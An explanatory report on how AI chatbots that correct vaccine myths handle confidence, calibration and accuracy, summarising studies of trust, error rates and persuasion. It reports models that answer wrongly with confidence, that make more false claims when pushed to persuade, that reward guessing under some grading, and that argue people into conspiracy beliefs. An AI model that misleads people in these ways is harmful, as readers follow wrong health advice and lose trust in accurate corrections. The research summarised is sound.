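Overconfidence tends to do its harm later, when new evidence contradicts the message. In a British experiment, people trusted a vaccine announcement equally whether or not it admitted uncertainty, but trust in the confident version fell further once the news got worse. Disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks has a greater downside than admitting uncertainty, because it can lower acceptance straight away even while it raises trust. Needless doubt also does harm, as the CDC's revised statement on vaccines and autism showed.

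### Three kinds of false confidence

One way a correction can sound too sure is by presenting an unsettled point as settled, as in "The COVID-19 vaccine will protect you against next winter's variants." Nobody can test a vaccine against a variant that doesn't exist yet. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, listed effectiveness against new variants among the open questions, and the question reopens with each new variant. "It will probably protect you against severe illness" would be a fairer claim.

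A correction can also overstate the evidence by leaving out a known rare harm. "COVID-19 vaccines have no serious side effects" is false because AstraZeneca's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in a small number of people, and the mRNA vaccines can cause inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. Even a true reply can mislead. If someone asks about clots and a bot answers only that billions of people have had a COVID-19 vaccine, the reader may conclude that there is no risk.

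A model can also sound equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells one parent that the MMR vaccine contains weakened live viruses and tells another, in the same tone, that the flu shot contains live flu virus. The first statement is correct, but the second is wrong because only the nasal spray flu vaccine contains live virus. The error also supports the myth that the shot can give you the flu. Neither parent can tell from the chatbot's tone whether to doubt the answer. Detecting this fault requires comparing how sure the chatbot sounds with how often it is right over many answers.

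### A worked example of calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a system makes 100 statements about vaccines, each with a stated confidence of 99%, and 90 are correct. Its calibration gap is 9 percentage points. A reader who relies on the stated confidence would expect one mistake, but there are ten.

The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy in one number:

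Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability that a statement is true, and o is 1 if it is true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Each of the 90 correct statements adds (0.99 − 1)², or 0.0001, and each of the ten mistakes adds (0.99 − 0)², or 0.9801. The total is 9.81, so the average over the 100 statements is about 0.098.

A second system makes the same ten mistakes but assigns 90% confidence to every statement. Each correct statement adds 0.01 and each mistake adds 0.81, which gives a score of 0.090. The difference between the two systems' scores, 0.0081, is the square of the 9-point gap (0.09²). The difference looks small because most of each score comes from the ten mistakes both systems make.

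| Stated confidence | Right | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on all 100 statements | 90 | 9 points | 0.098 |
| 90% on all 100 statements | 90 | None | 0.090 |
| 99% on 80 statements, 50% on 20 | All 80, and 10 of the 20 | About 1 point | 0.050 |

The second system is perfectly calibrated but not much help, because it doesn't show which ten statements are wrong. An "AI can make mistakes" notice under every answer has the same weakness. The third system also makes ten mistakes, but it shows the reader which 20 statements need checking, and it scores much better.

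Health replies rarely contain percentages, so anyone testing a correction bot has to judge how sure its wording sounds. People disagree widely about what phrases like "very confident" mean, so a bot's calibration is harder to measure than this example suggests.

### How often models guess

Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of difficult factual questions in six fields, including health. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining or answering only in part, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

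In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for the share of these questions it answers correctly.

A reader who trusts every answer can therefore be misled more often by the model that answers the most questions correctly. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The firm also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable's score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. On these estimates, Carbon's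 full answers were right about 93% of the time, and Fable's about 76%.

Grading can encourage language models to guess. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess can only help. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model trained with the first kind of grading is never rewarded for saying it doesn't know.

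These rates don't measure calibration directly, because an answer can be a guess and still express uncertainty. They also come from questions chosen to be hard. Whether MMR causes autism is one of the best-documented questions in medicine, so a model has little need to guess the answer (the next section covers error rates on vaccine questions). The guessing rate matters more for questions about an unfamiliar ingredient, a local outbreak or a new rumour.

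### What readers make of a model's doubts

Even if models reported their doubts accurately, readers would still have to take those doubts into account. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person looked at a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about houseplant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either correct or wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

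Some participants saw only the chatbot's answer. Others also saw a factuality indicator, a feature meant to help them judge whether the answer was true. The indicator was a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), a set of source icons, or source icons with a sentence (for example, that not all the sources agreed). Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

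The indicators made little difference. People told that confidence was high rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those told that it was low. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the confidence level, which the researchers had assigned at random, affected ratings as much as the answer's correctness did. People were more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, whichever indicator they saw.

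Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer mattered. Trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the chatbot had been right and fell by 1.42 points if it had been wrong. It fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that a confident error violates an expectation the indicator created, and they recommend erring on the side of caution.

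That advice may be sensible, but the result supports it less than it seems to. High confidence had made people more favourable to begin with, so their opinion had more room to drop. A larger drop doesn't show that they ended up trusting the chatbot less than people who had seen a low-confidence label. Each participant also saw only one answer, in a screenshot, so the result can't show whether people who use a well-calibrated chatbot for months would learn to heed its warnings.

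Another problem with percentages is that people can interpret them differently. Of the eight chatbot users the researchers interviewed, some took a confidence figure to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Confidence figures are meant to encourage checking, but they might lead a reader like this to check less.

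Earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review had mixed results too. In one, highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answers made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. Another found that openings such as "I'm not sure, but" affect how much people trust and rely on an answer, and that small changes in wording matter a great deal. A correction bot that expresses general doubt could therefore lead readers to distrust true statements as well as false ones. It seems better to say exactly which point is uncertain and why, though the experiment did not test that kind of explanation.

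### Hedged and direct corrections

Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, tested whether admitting doubt makes a public correction less persuasive to the person who posted the claim. They showed 2,228 Americans true and false political headlines as if on social media. The 1,589 who said they would share a false one then imagined receiving a public comment that corrected them.

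The direct comment called the story "definitely not true". The hedged one began "I'm not sure about this article" and added that it might not be true. Both then mentioned and linked to a fact-check by the website Snopes, and some versions explained that the story came from a site that deliberately invents news.

People found the hedged comment more polite and less aggressive, and thought slightly better of its author. But hedging did not make them clearly more likely to reply, to accept the correction in their replies, or to say the headline now seemed less accurate. Acceptance was slightly higher with hedging, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Adding the explanation made no clear difference either.

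Martel and colleagues warn that many of their estimates were imprecise, so the trial does not show that the two styles work equally well. Hedging would probably have had to weaken the correction a lot for the trial to detect it, and there was no sign of such a large effect. The trial therefore gives a bot's designer little reason to demand confidence for the sake of persuasion, as Anik and colleagues' prompt does.

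The headlines were false, so the direct comment was not overconfident and nothing later contradicted it. The trial therefore can't show what happens when someone says "definitely" and turns out to be wrong.

### When the evidence changes

Batteux and colleagues tested certain and uncertain vaccine announcements on 328 British adults in November 2020, before people knew much about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a new vaccine. In the certain version, the representative confirmed that it was 60% effective and promised it would significantly reduce infections. In the uncertain version, the representative put its effectiveness between 50% and 70%, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and said it would "hopefully" reduce infections.

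Everyone then imagined that a week had passed and that they had looked up the most reliable research, which put the vaccine's effectiveness closer to 40%.

At first, both groups were about equally willing to be vaccinated and trusted the representative about equally, although the researchers had expected the uncertain announcement to do worse. After the bad news, willingness and trust fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had heard the certain version. For both outcomes, the difference between the falls had a Cohen's d of 0.34, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.56.

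After the bad news, people who had heard the certain version trusted the representative less (d = 0.34). They were also less willing to be vaccinated (d = 0.20), but that difference could be due to chance.

The uncertain announcement was also wrong, since 40% is below its range. Admitting that the data were limited still seems to have reduced the disappointment. But the two versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the more tentative promises were responsible.

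*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, describes a December 2020 experiment with 2,165 British adults that tested the effect of adding a range to an estimate. Participants read about either a hypothetical vaccine's effectiveness or its risk of serious side effects. Everyone who read about the same property saw the same central estimate. Some also saw a range around it, and others saw the range with an explanation of why the figure could not be exact. Later in the survey, most participants read an update saying the true figure was at the bad end of the range. For side effects, the figure rose from 2 in 10,000 people to 6 in 10,000.

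Giving a range did not reduce willingness to be vaccinated. The only drawback was that people who saw the range for side effects with an explanation rated the vaccine slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The explanation mentioned that some side effects could appear too late for the trials to detect.

After the disappointing update on effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to be vaccinated than people who had seen only the single figure. The result for side effects was in the same direction but fell just short of significance. The range did much less to protect people's opinion of how safe or effective the vaccine was. That seems right, since people should think less of a vaccine that works less well than expected. The range mainly made the bad news less surprising, and people who had seen one were more likely to say the vaccine had performed as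 expected.

Research reviewed by Stedtnitz and colleagues suggests that expressing uncertainty in vague words reduces trust in a figure and its source, whereas giving a numerical range usually doesn't. People react worst to uncertainty that comes from disagreement among experts. "Between 50% and 70%, because the trial was small" is therefore probably a safer way to admit doubt than "we don't really know how well it works".

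Both experiments have limits that matter for corrections. The vaccines were hypothetical, the bad news arrived within minutes, and most of Stedtnitz and colleagues' participants were keen to be vaccinated. Stedtnitz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kelp and colleagues in which an uncertain message reduced vaccine acceptance, especially among people who were already reluctant. That message was also vaguer and less positive than the one it was compared with, so uncertainty may not have been the cause. Still, the encouraging results may not hold for a correction bot, which mostly answers reluctant people.

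### Persuading now or being believed later

Admitting that a vaccine has a drawback is harder than admitting that an estimate is imprecise. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of disclosing such drawbacks in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, which reports experiments with more than 13,000 people, about half Danish and half American. They compared vague descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine with specific ones that disclosed either good or bad features. For example, participants might read that the vaccine was "sufficiently effective" (vague) or that it was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine (specific and negative).

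Disclosing the vaccine's bad features reduced acceptance of it but increased trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

This creates a conflict for a health agency. During an outbreak, someone who declines a vaccine may die within weeks or infect others, while the benefit of greater trust may not come until the next crisis. An official who thinks only about this month has a reason to leave out the drawback, and so does a developer who judges a bot by how many people it persuades in a single conversation.

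The counterargument is that the agency will need the same people to believe it again. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen says that openness "ensures long-term trust", which matters for later doses and for the next health emergency. Hiding a side effect also works only until people hear about it from someone else. And a fall in acceptance isn't always a failure of communication, since it is sensible to become more hesitant after learning that a vaccine is less safe than the alternative.

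The evidence favours candour, though less conclusively than Petersen's comment suggests. Vague reassurance looks like a poor choice because it reduced trust without increasing acceptance. Leaving out a specific drawback is more tempting, since disclosing one did reduce acceptance. None of these experiments tracked participants' next real vaccination decision, so it is still an assumption that trust gained today will lead to more vaccinations later.

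*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 61% felt that key information was missing, including information about harms and uncertainties, and about 91% complained that the communication was hard to understand. The survey can't show that more openness would have prevented their scepticism, because it had no comparison group and people can be wrong about why they hold an opinion.

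A British trial from April 2021 gives better evidence on part of this question. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, adults found a balanced account of the evidence on COVID-19 vaccines no less trustworthy than a message written to persuade. People with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found the balanced account slightly more trustworthy. These are the readers a correction most needs to reach, although the result concerns trust in the message and not willingness to vaccinate. (The section on trust in public health covers two-sided corrections.)

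The same admission of uncertainty may also affect two readers differently. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) report in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the effect on trust depends on whether the evidence fits what the reader already believes. The average effect across the public could therefore be a poor guide to how the person who posted the myth will react.

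### The harm in needless doubt

A correction need not sound uncertain about everything. On 19 November 2025, the CDC published new wording on vaccines and autism, claiming that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, pointed out that this contradicts decades of research.

In an experiment with 2,989 American adults, Robert Böhm and colleagues compared the new wording with the old, which had said plainly that there is no link. A third group read neither version. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that people who read the new version were less willing to vaccinate, thought vaccines riskier, trusted the CDC less and were more likely to accept conspiracy-based reasoning. The effects were similar across political affiliations.

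The new text hedged by saying that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism, but it also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. That accusation could explain much of the fall in trust and the rise in conspiracy-based reasoning. The experiment shows that this official text does harm, but it can't show how much of the harm comes from the hedge alone.

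A hedge alone could plausibly do a lot of harm because so many people are undecided. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism. Most people were unsure about the myth. An unsure reader may take "not ruled out" to mean that scientists think a link is quite possible.

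No study can rule out every possible effect of a vaccine on every child, but the same is true of almost anything a child eats or touches. Health agencies don't include this caveat in advice about everyday foods, so including it only for vaccines suggests that scientists are still debating the question. A statement can be literally true and still leave readers far less certain than the evidence warrants, which is as miscalibrated as overconfidence.

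Böhm's co-author Lau Lilleholt Harpviken similarly warns in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". The researchers accept openness about uncertainty, but want writers to keep it in proportion and present it alongside everything else that is known.

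An instruction to sound confident in every reply can't achieve this, and neither can an instruction to hedge in every reply. The level of certainty has to vary from one claim to the next, sometimes within a few sentences. A reply to the worried parent from the first section could do it like this:

> Vaccines do not cause autism. Researchers have looked for a link in very large studies and found none. The MMR vaccine can cause a fever, and in rare cases the fever brings on a seizure, which is frightening but seldom does lasting harm. Genes play a large part in autism, but scientists can't yet explain every case.

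## How often are machine-written corrections wrong, and what does a wrong one do?

Language models usually correct well-known vaccine myths accurately, but they make more mistakes about doses, age limits and who should not have a vaccine. A wrong correction can change a reader's mind about as much as a right one, and readers often don't notice the mistake. If most of the posts a bot checks are true, wrongly correcting even a small share of them can cancel much of the good it does.

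A correction can be wrong because it contradicts a true post, or because it rightly rejects a myth but gets a fact wrong in the explanation. The reply in the first section that said the MMR vaccine contains killed viruses made the second kind of mistake, which is the kind that tests of vaccine knowledge mostly measure.

### Myths are easier than doses

The largest of these tests is VaxEval, a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines in English, Spanish and Chinese. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven models tested in October 2024 and six newer ones tested in July 2025. The table shows how often some of them answered correctly.

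| Model | Tested | All questions | Myths | Dosing and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | October 2024 | 77.9% | 88.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | October 2024 | 90.3% | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | July 2025 | 87.4% | 94.0% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2025 | 89.6% | 95.7% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | July 2025 | 90.2% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | July 2025 | 85.3% | 96.7% | 83.1% |

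Across all 13 models, 7.0% of answers about myths were wrong, compared with 17.5% of answers about dosing and recommendations. The models probably did better on myths because thousands of web pages explain why vaccines don't cause autism, while the right dose depends on details such as the person's age and past vaccinations.

Chen and colleagues sorted a sample of 150 wrong answers by type. About half were overgeneralisations, broad statements that ignored a rule specific to the vaccine. Roughly a third broke rules about dose intervals, age groups or contraindications, which are reasons why someone should not have a vaccine. For example, one answer recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over who needed three, and another failed to recognise pregnancy as a reason to avoid a live vaccine.

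The pregnancy mistake could easily turn up in a correction. A bot might correctly tell a pregnant woman that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, then encourage her to get the vaccine while pregnant. Because her question was about a myth, a test that checks only whether the bot corrects myths would count the answer as a success.

In *Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?*, Koh, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) give an older example of overgeneralisation in conversation. They put 15 common doubts about vaccines to GPT-3.5 in October 2023, and the answers were mostly accurate. But when a 28-year-old man asked why he should have the HPV vaccine, the model accurately listed its benefits and suggested seeing a doctor without mentioning that American guidelines recommend it routinely only up to the age of 26. From 27 to 45, they leave the decision to the patient and doctor.

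Average accuracy in VaxEval was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. The gap was far wider for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which in October 2024 answered 88.4% of the English questions correctly but only 45.5% of the Chinese ones. Part of the average difference comes from the questions, because the Spanish and Chinese sets were not translations of the English one. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 100 questions matched across the languages, each model did about equally well in all three. The few differences were mostly about safety and dosing.

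Multiple-choice scores are only a rough guide to errors in real replies. Having four options makes the task easier, because a model can pick a right answer that it would not have produced unprompted, but it can also make the task harder, because the model can't explain that the answer depends on the patient. Real replies also usually make several claims. If each reply makes five claims, each claim has a 98% chance of being right, and mistakes occur independently, about one reply in ten will contain an error.

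### Tests from 2026

Newer models do better, though not uniformly. Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, asked four free chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish between 24 and 27 March 2026. Gemini 3 answered 98% correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 97%, Microsoft's Copilot 92% and ChatGPT-5.3 86%. The gap between Gemini and ChatGPT is unlikely to be due to chance. Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on versions of GPT-5.3, and their scores could differ by chance.

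The chatbots erred most often on questions about COVID-19 vaccines for children and about which vaccines Poland requires or recommends. ChatGPT and Copilot both wrongly answered a question about the myth that the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines causes long-term side effects, which a correction bot would often have to correct. All four chatbots gave a wrong answer to the same question about the chickenpox vaccine. They may share a gap in their knowledge, or the question may have been ambiguous.

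Siebielec and Raciborski also asked each chatbot to list the main advantages and disadvantages of universal vaccine mandates in up to 200 words. They judged the answers factually correct but too vague to be a reader's only source. Vague answers are less likely to be false but also less useful to a parent with a particular worry.

Ross describes an informal test of ChatGPT in October 2026, in which staff at a University of Pennsylvania research centre asked it about the measles vaccine. Pennsylvania had recorded over 1,000 measles cases that year, more than any other state. ChatGPT recommended two doses, gave the right ages for them and put their effectiveness at 97%. It also said that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, and explained what each ingredient was for. The test produced no score.

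The staff then tried to get help with refusing the vaccine. When they asked what a parent could tell a doctor to support that decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help write questions about the parent's concerns. It did find a practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children, but pointed out that a practice that accepts them may not be willing to sign an exemption.

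ChatGPT did less well when the staff asked for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine. It said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that other research had contradicted, but then listed none. Papers on real side effects exist, and ChatGPT mentioned one such effect, fever-related seizures, in another answer. A suspicious parent could easily take the missing list as evidence that the chatbot was hiding something.

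The test is reassuring about the questions parents ask most, which are also the ones that models answer best. It included no difficult cases, such as a child with a weakened immune system or a traveller who has missed a dose, where VaxEval suggests that mistakes are more likely. (The next section covers America.gov, the US government's chatbot.)

### Giving the model the evidence

Chen and colleagues recommend having models retrieve official vaccine guidelines and checking doses and ages against a machine-readable table. They tested neither idea, but an experiment on political claims suggests that good documents can make a large difference.

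*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The study measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the claims that deserve each rating and rarely gives that rating to other claims. Standard models without outside sources scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search raised scores moderately. Giving the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles more than tripled scores on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

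A model loses credit for calling a claim "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire", so the low scores make the models look worse than they would to most readers. The high scores are inflated because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and a model that found the matching article only had to copy it. Copying a verdict is a sensible way to handle an old myth that professionals have already checked, but it can't help with a new rumour that they haven't. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may search the web better.

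### What a wrong verdict does to belief

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong fact-checks by GPT-3.5 misled readers. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half true. Some people saw only the headlines, while others also saw a fact-check by the model or by professionals. One set of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another whether they would share it.

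GPT-3.5 identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labelling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers on 13. The model had no access to recent news, so it often replied that something was possible but that it had no information about it.

When the model wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by 12.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.89 to 18.67). When the model was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points (interval 1.69 to 16.35). People may have read "it is possible" as mild support for the story, but the experiment did not test why.

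These two results come from an unplanned analysis of only four true headlines and two false ones, and other headlines might have given different numbers. The planned analysis compared discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines. The model's fact-checks did not detectably change discernment (a fall of 4.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 0.9), while professional fact-checks improved it by 18 points.

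Professional fact-checks improved discernment mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. GPT-3.5 could rarely do this because it confirmed so few of them. The value of a correction system therefore depends partly on how well it recognises true claims, which a count of the myths it catches does not measure.

Later work with a better model had more encouraging results. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 705 Americans question a chatbot about political headlines. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with live web search, and gave a verdict before citing its sources. People rated their trust in each headline before and after the conversation. When the chatbot was right, trust rose for true headlines and fell for false ones, even if its politics differed from the reader's.

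People also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or could not reach a verdict. The newer model helped readers because it was right more often, but they were still willing to follow it when it was wrong. The size of the changes is less certain. Everyone rated the same headlines before and after seeing a verdict, and some people may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected them to.

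Both experiments concern political news, so a wrong verdict on a vaccine could have a larger or smaller effect. Fewer people already have an opinion about whether a new vaccine is safe in pregnancy than about a politician in the headlines, and people without an opinion have less reason to doubt a confident answer.

### Following an adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps making mistakes, but only if somebody tells them about the mistakes.

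Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with a model. For the first four, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the others received no feedback.

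In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The model argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who talked to the model gave up their correct answer.

| The model's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
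| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, 48% of students followed the model that had always been wrong, and 38% followed the one that had always been right. This difference could easily be due to chance. Each group had only about 50 people, so the true rate for the always-wrong model could be anywhere from about 34% to 62%.

The second experiment also gave no feedback, and its last question was one that people had been unsure about. The model persuaded 89% of people after four wrong answers and 90% after four right ones. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

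Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but made them more likely to accept the good one's mistakes. After seeing the model proved right four times, 67% of students abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of. People could also accept the rare mistakes of a health bot with an excellent record, because they would have good reason to trust it.

Readers of a health correction rarely find out whether it was right, whereas users of a weather app can check the forecast the next day. Someone who wrongly skips a vaccine may never catch the disease, and someone who follows bad advice about a dose may never learn that it was bad.

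Jones and colleagues told the model in these experiments to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. They also asked participants not to look anything up, whereas a worried parent can check other web pages. The results therefore suggest how far a persuasive model can mislead people, but they probably overstate how often an ordinary chatbot's accidental errors would mislead them.

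In research on simpler kinds of advice, people resist AI more, and they seem to ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising false headlines. When people were right and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 80% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its advice only 34% of the time.

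Whether the AI argued for its answer may help explain the difference between the two sets of results. The AI in Berger and colleagues' main analysis gave a verdict or a probability without arguing for it. Jones and colleagues also tested a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. Without feedback, only 16% to 19% of students gave up their correct answer, close to the 20% who did so in Berger and colleagues' data. Conversation more than doubled the rate. A short label on a post may therefore do little harm when it is wrong, while a chatbot that can answer objections may do much more.

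People could tell true answers from false ones to some extent. On the first four questions in the third experiment, students without feedback accepted the model's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. They had been confident about these questions and probably knew enough to spot a weak argument. True answers had no such advantage in the experiments where people knew little about the last question, which is when they are most likely to ask a chatbot.

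### More claims and less accuracy

*Just the Facts* found that debunking conversations work because of the evidence in them. But attempts to make models more persuasive have also made them less accurate, so relying on evidence may not be a safeguard against false claims, even though true claims ought to have better evidence.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about political issues with 76,977 British adults, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best of the strategies they tried. Its average persuasive effect was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

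The same instruction made some models much less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training also reduced accuracy, but by less. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies raised the persuasive effect of small and large versions of Llama 3.1 by 2.3 points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

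The evidence suggests that lies are not more persuasive than facts. The researchers also told one model to use invented information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making more claims. A model asked for a long list of facts probably gives the most reliable ones first, then adds others that are less reliable.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models were more persuasive, apparently because they could supply more information. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a human's messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters.

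The researchers then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This difference is limited evidence that accuracy matters less to persuasion, because groups that made more claims also tended to make more accurate ones, and 13 groups are too few to separate the two effects with confidence.

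More worryingly, people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If readers can't filter out the errors, the people who build and run a correction bot have to do so.

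When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single wrong correction may therefore do little lasting damage to people's opinions, but people can decide about a vaccine the same week, before the effect fades.

Developers who reward a health bot for changing minds may also be rewarding it for adding claims that nobody has checked. Keeping replies short limits the number of possible errors, and in *Just the Facts* it did not detectably weaken the correction.

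### When a model argues for the falsehood

If evidence persuades people whether or not it is sound, a model should be able to spread false beliefs as well as correct them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* tested this with 2,724 Americans who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it.

The first of the three experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose 13.7 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory (interval 12.3 to 15.1) and fell 12.1 points when it argued against it (interval 10.2 to 14.2). The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. For theories about COVID-19, belief rose about 20 points and fell about 17. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results overall.

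Participants preferred the model that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative, and thought it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more. This may be because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the misleading model was agreeing with them. User ratings are therefore a poor way to judge whether a chatbot's claims are true.

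The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told the misled participants what had happened, and the model corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. This suggests that a bot's operator can repair the damage from a wrong reply by sending a clear correction to the people who read it.

But the repair was made under unusually good conditions. It came immediately, everyone received it, and it included an admission that the model had misled them. On social media, most people who read a wrong reply will have moved on before anyone notices the mistake. Someone who has already acted on the reply may not be able to undo what they did.

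The third experiment tested a way to prevent the harm. The researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.8 points (interval 2.8 to 6.9), while its effect when debunking them held at 11.2 (interval 9.0 to 13.5). In about 15% of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, it did not really do so, and it often argued against the theory once it began to present accurate facts.

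Truth had an advantage when the model had to use only accurate facts. But the remaining 4.8-point effect shows that accurate facts can still mislead when a model picks them selectively or leaves out context. For example, a model could truthfully say that reports of illness after a vaccine had doubled without adding that twice as many people had received it.

The instruction would probably do less for a correction bot, which isn't trying to deceive anyone. It can stop a model from using claims it can recognise as false, but not from making mistakes it doesn't know about. On a scale from 0 to 100, the instruction raised the average accuracy of claims supporting conspiracy theories from 77 to 90, while claims against them rose only from 89 to 91.

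### When most posts are true

How often a bot's replies are wrong depends on how good the bot is and how many of the posts it checks are false. An example with assumed numbers shows why.

Suppose a bot checks 1,000 posts about vaccines, of which 100 are false. It replies correctly to 90 of the false posts, but it also wrongly "corrects" 45 of the 900 true ones. One in three of its 135 replies is therefore wrong, even though it catches 90% of false posts and leaves 95% of true ones alone.

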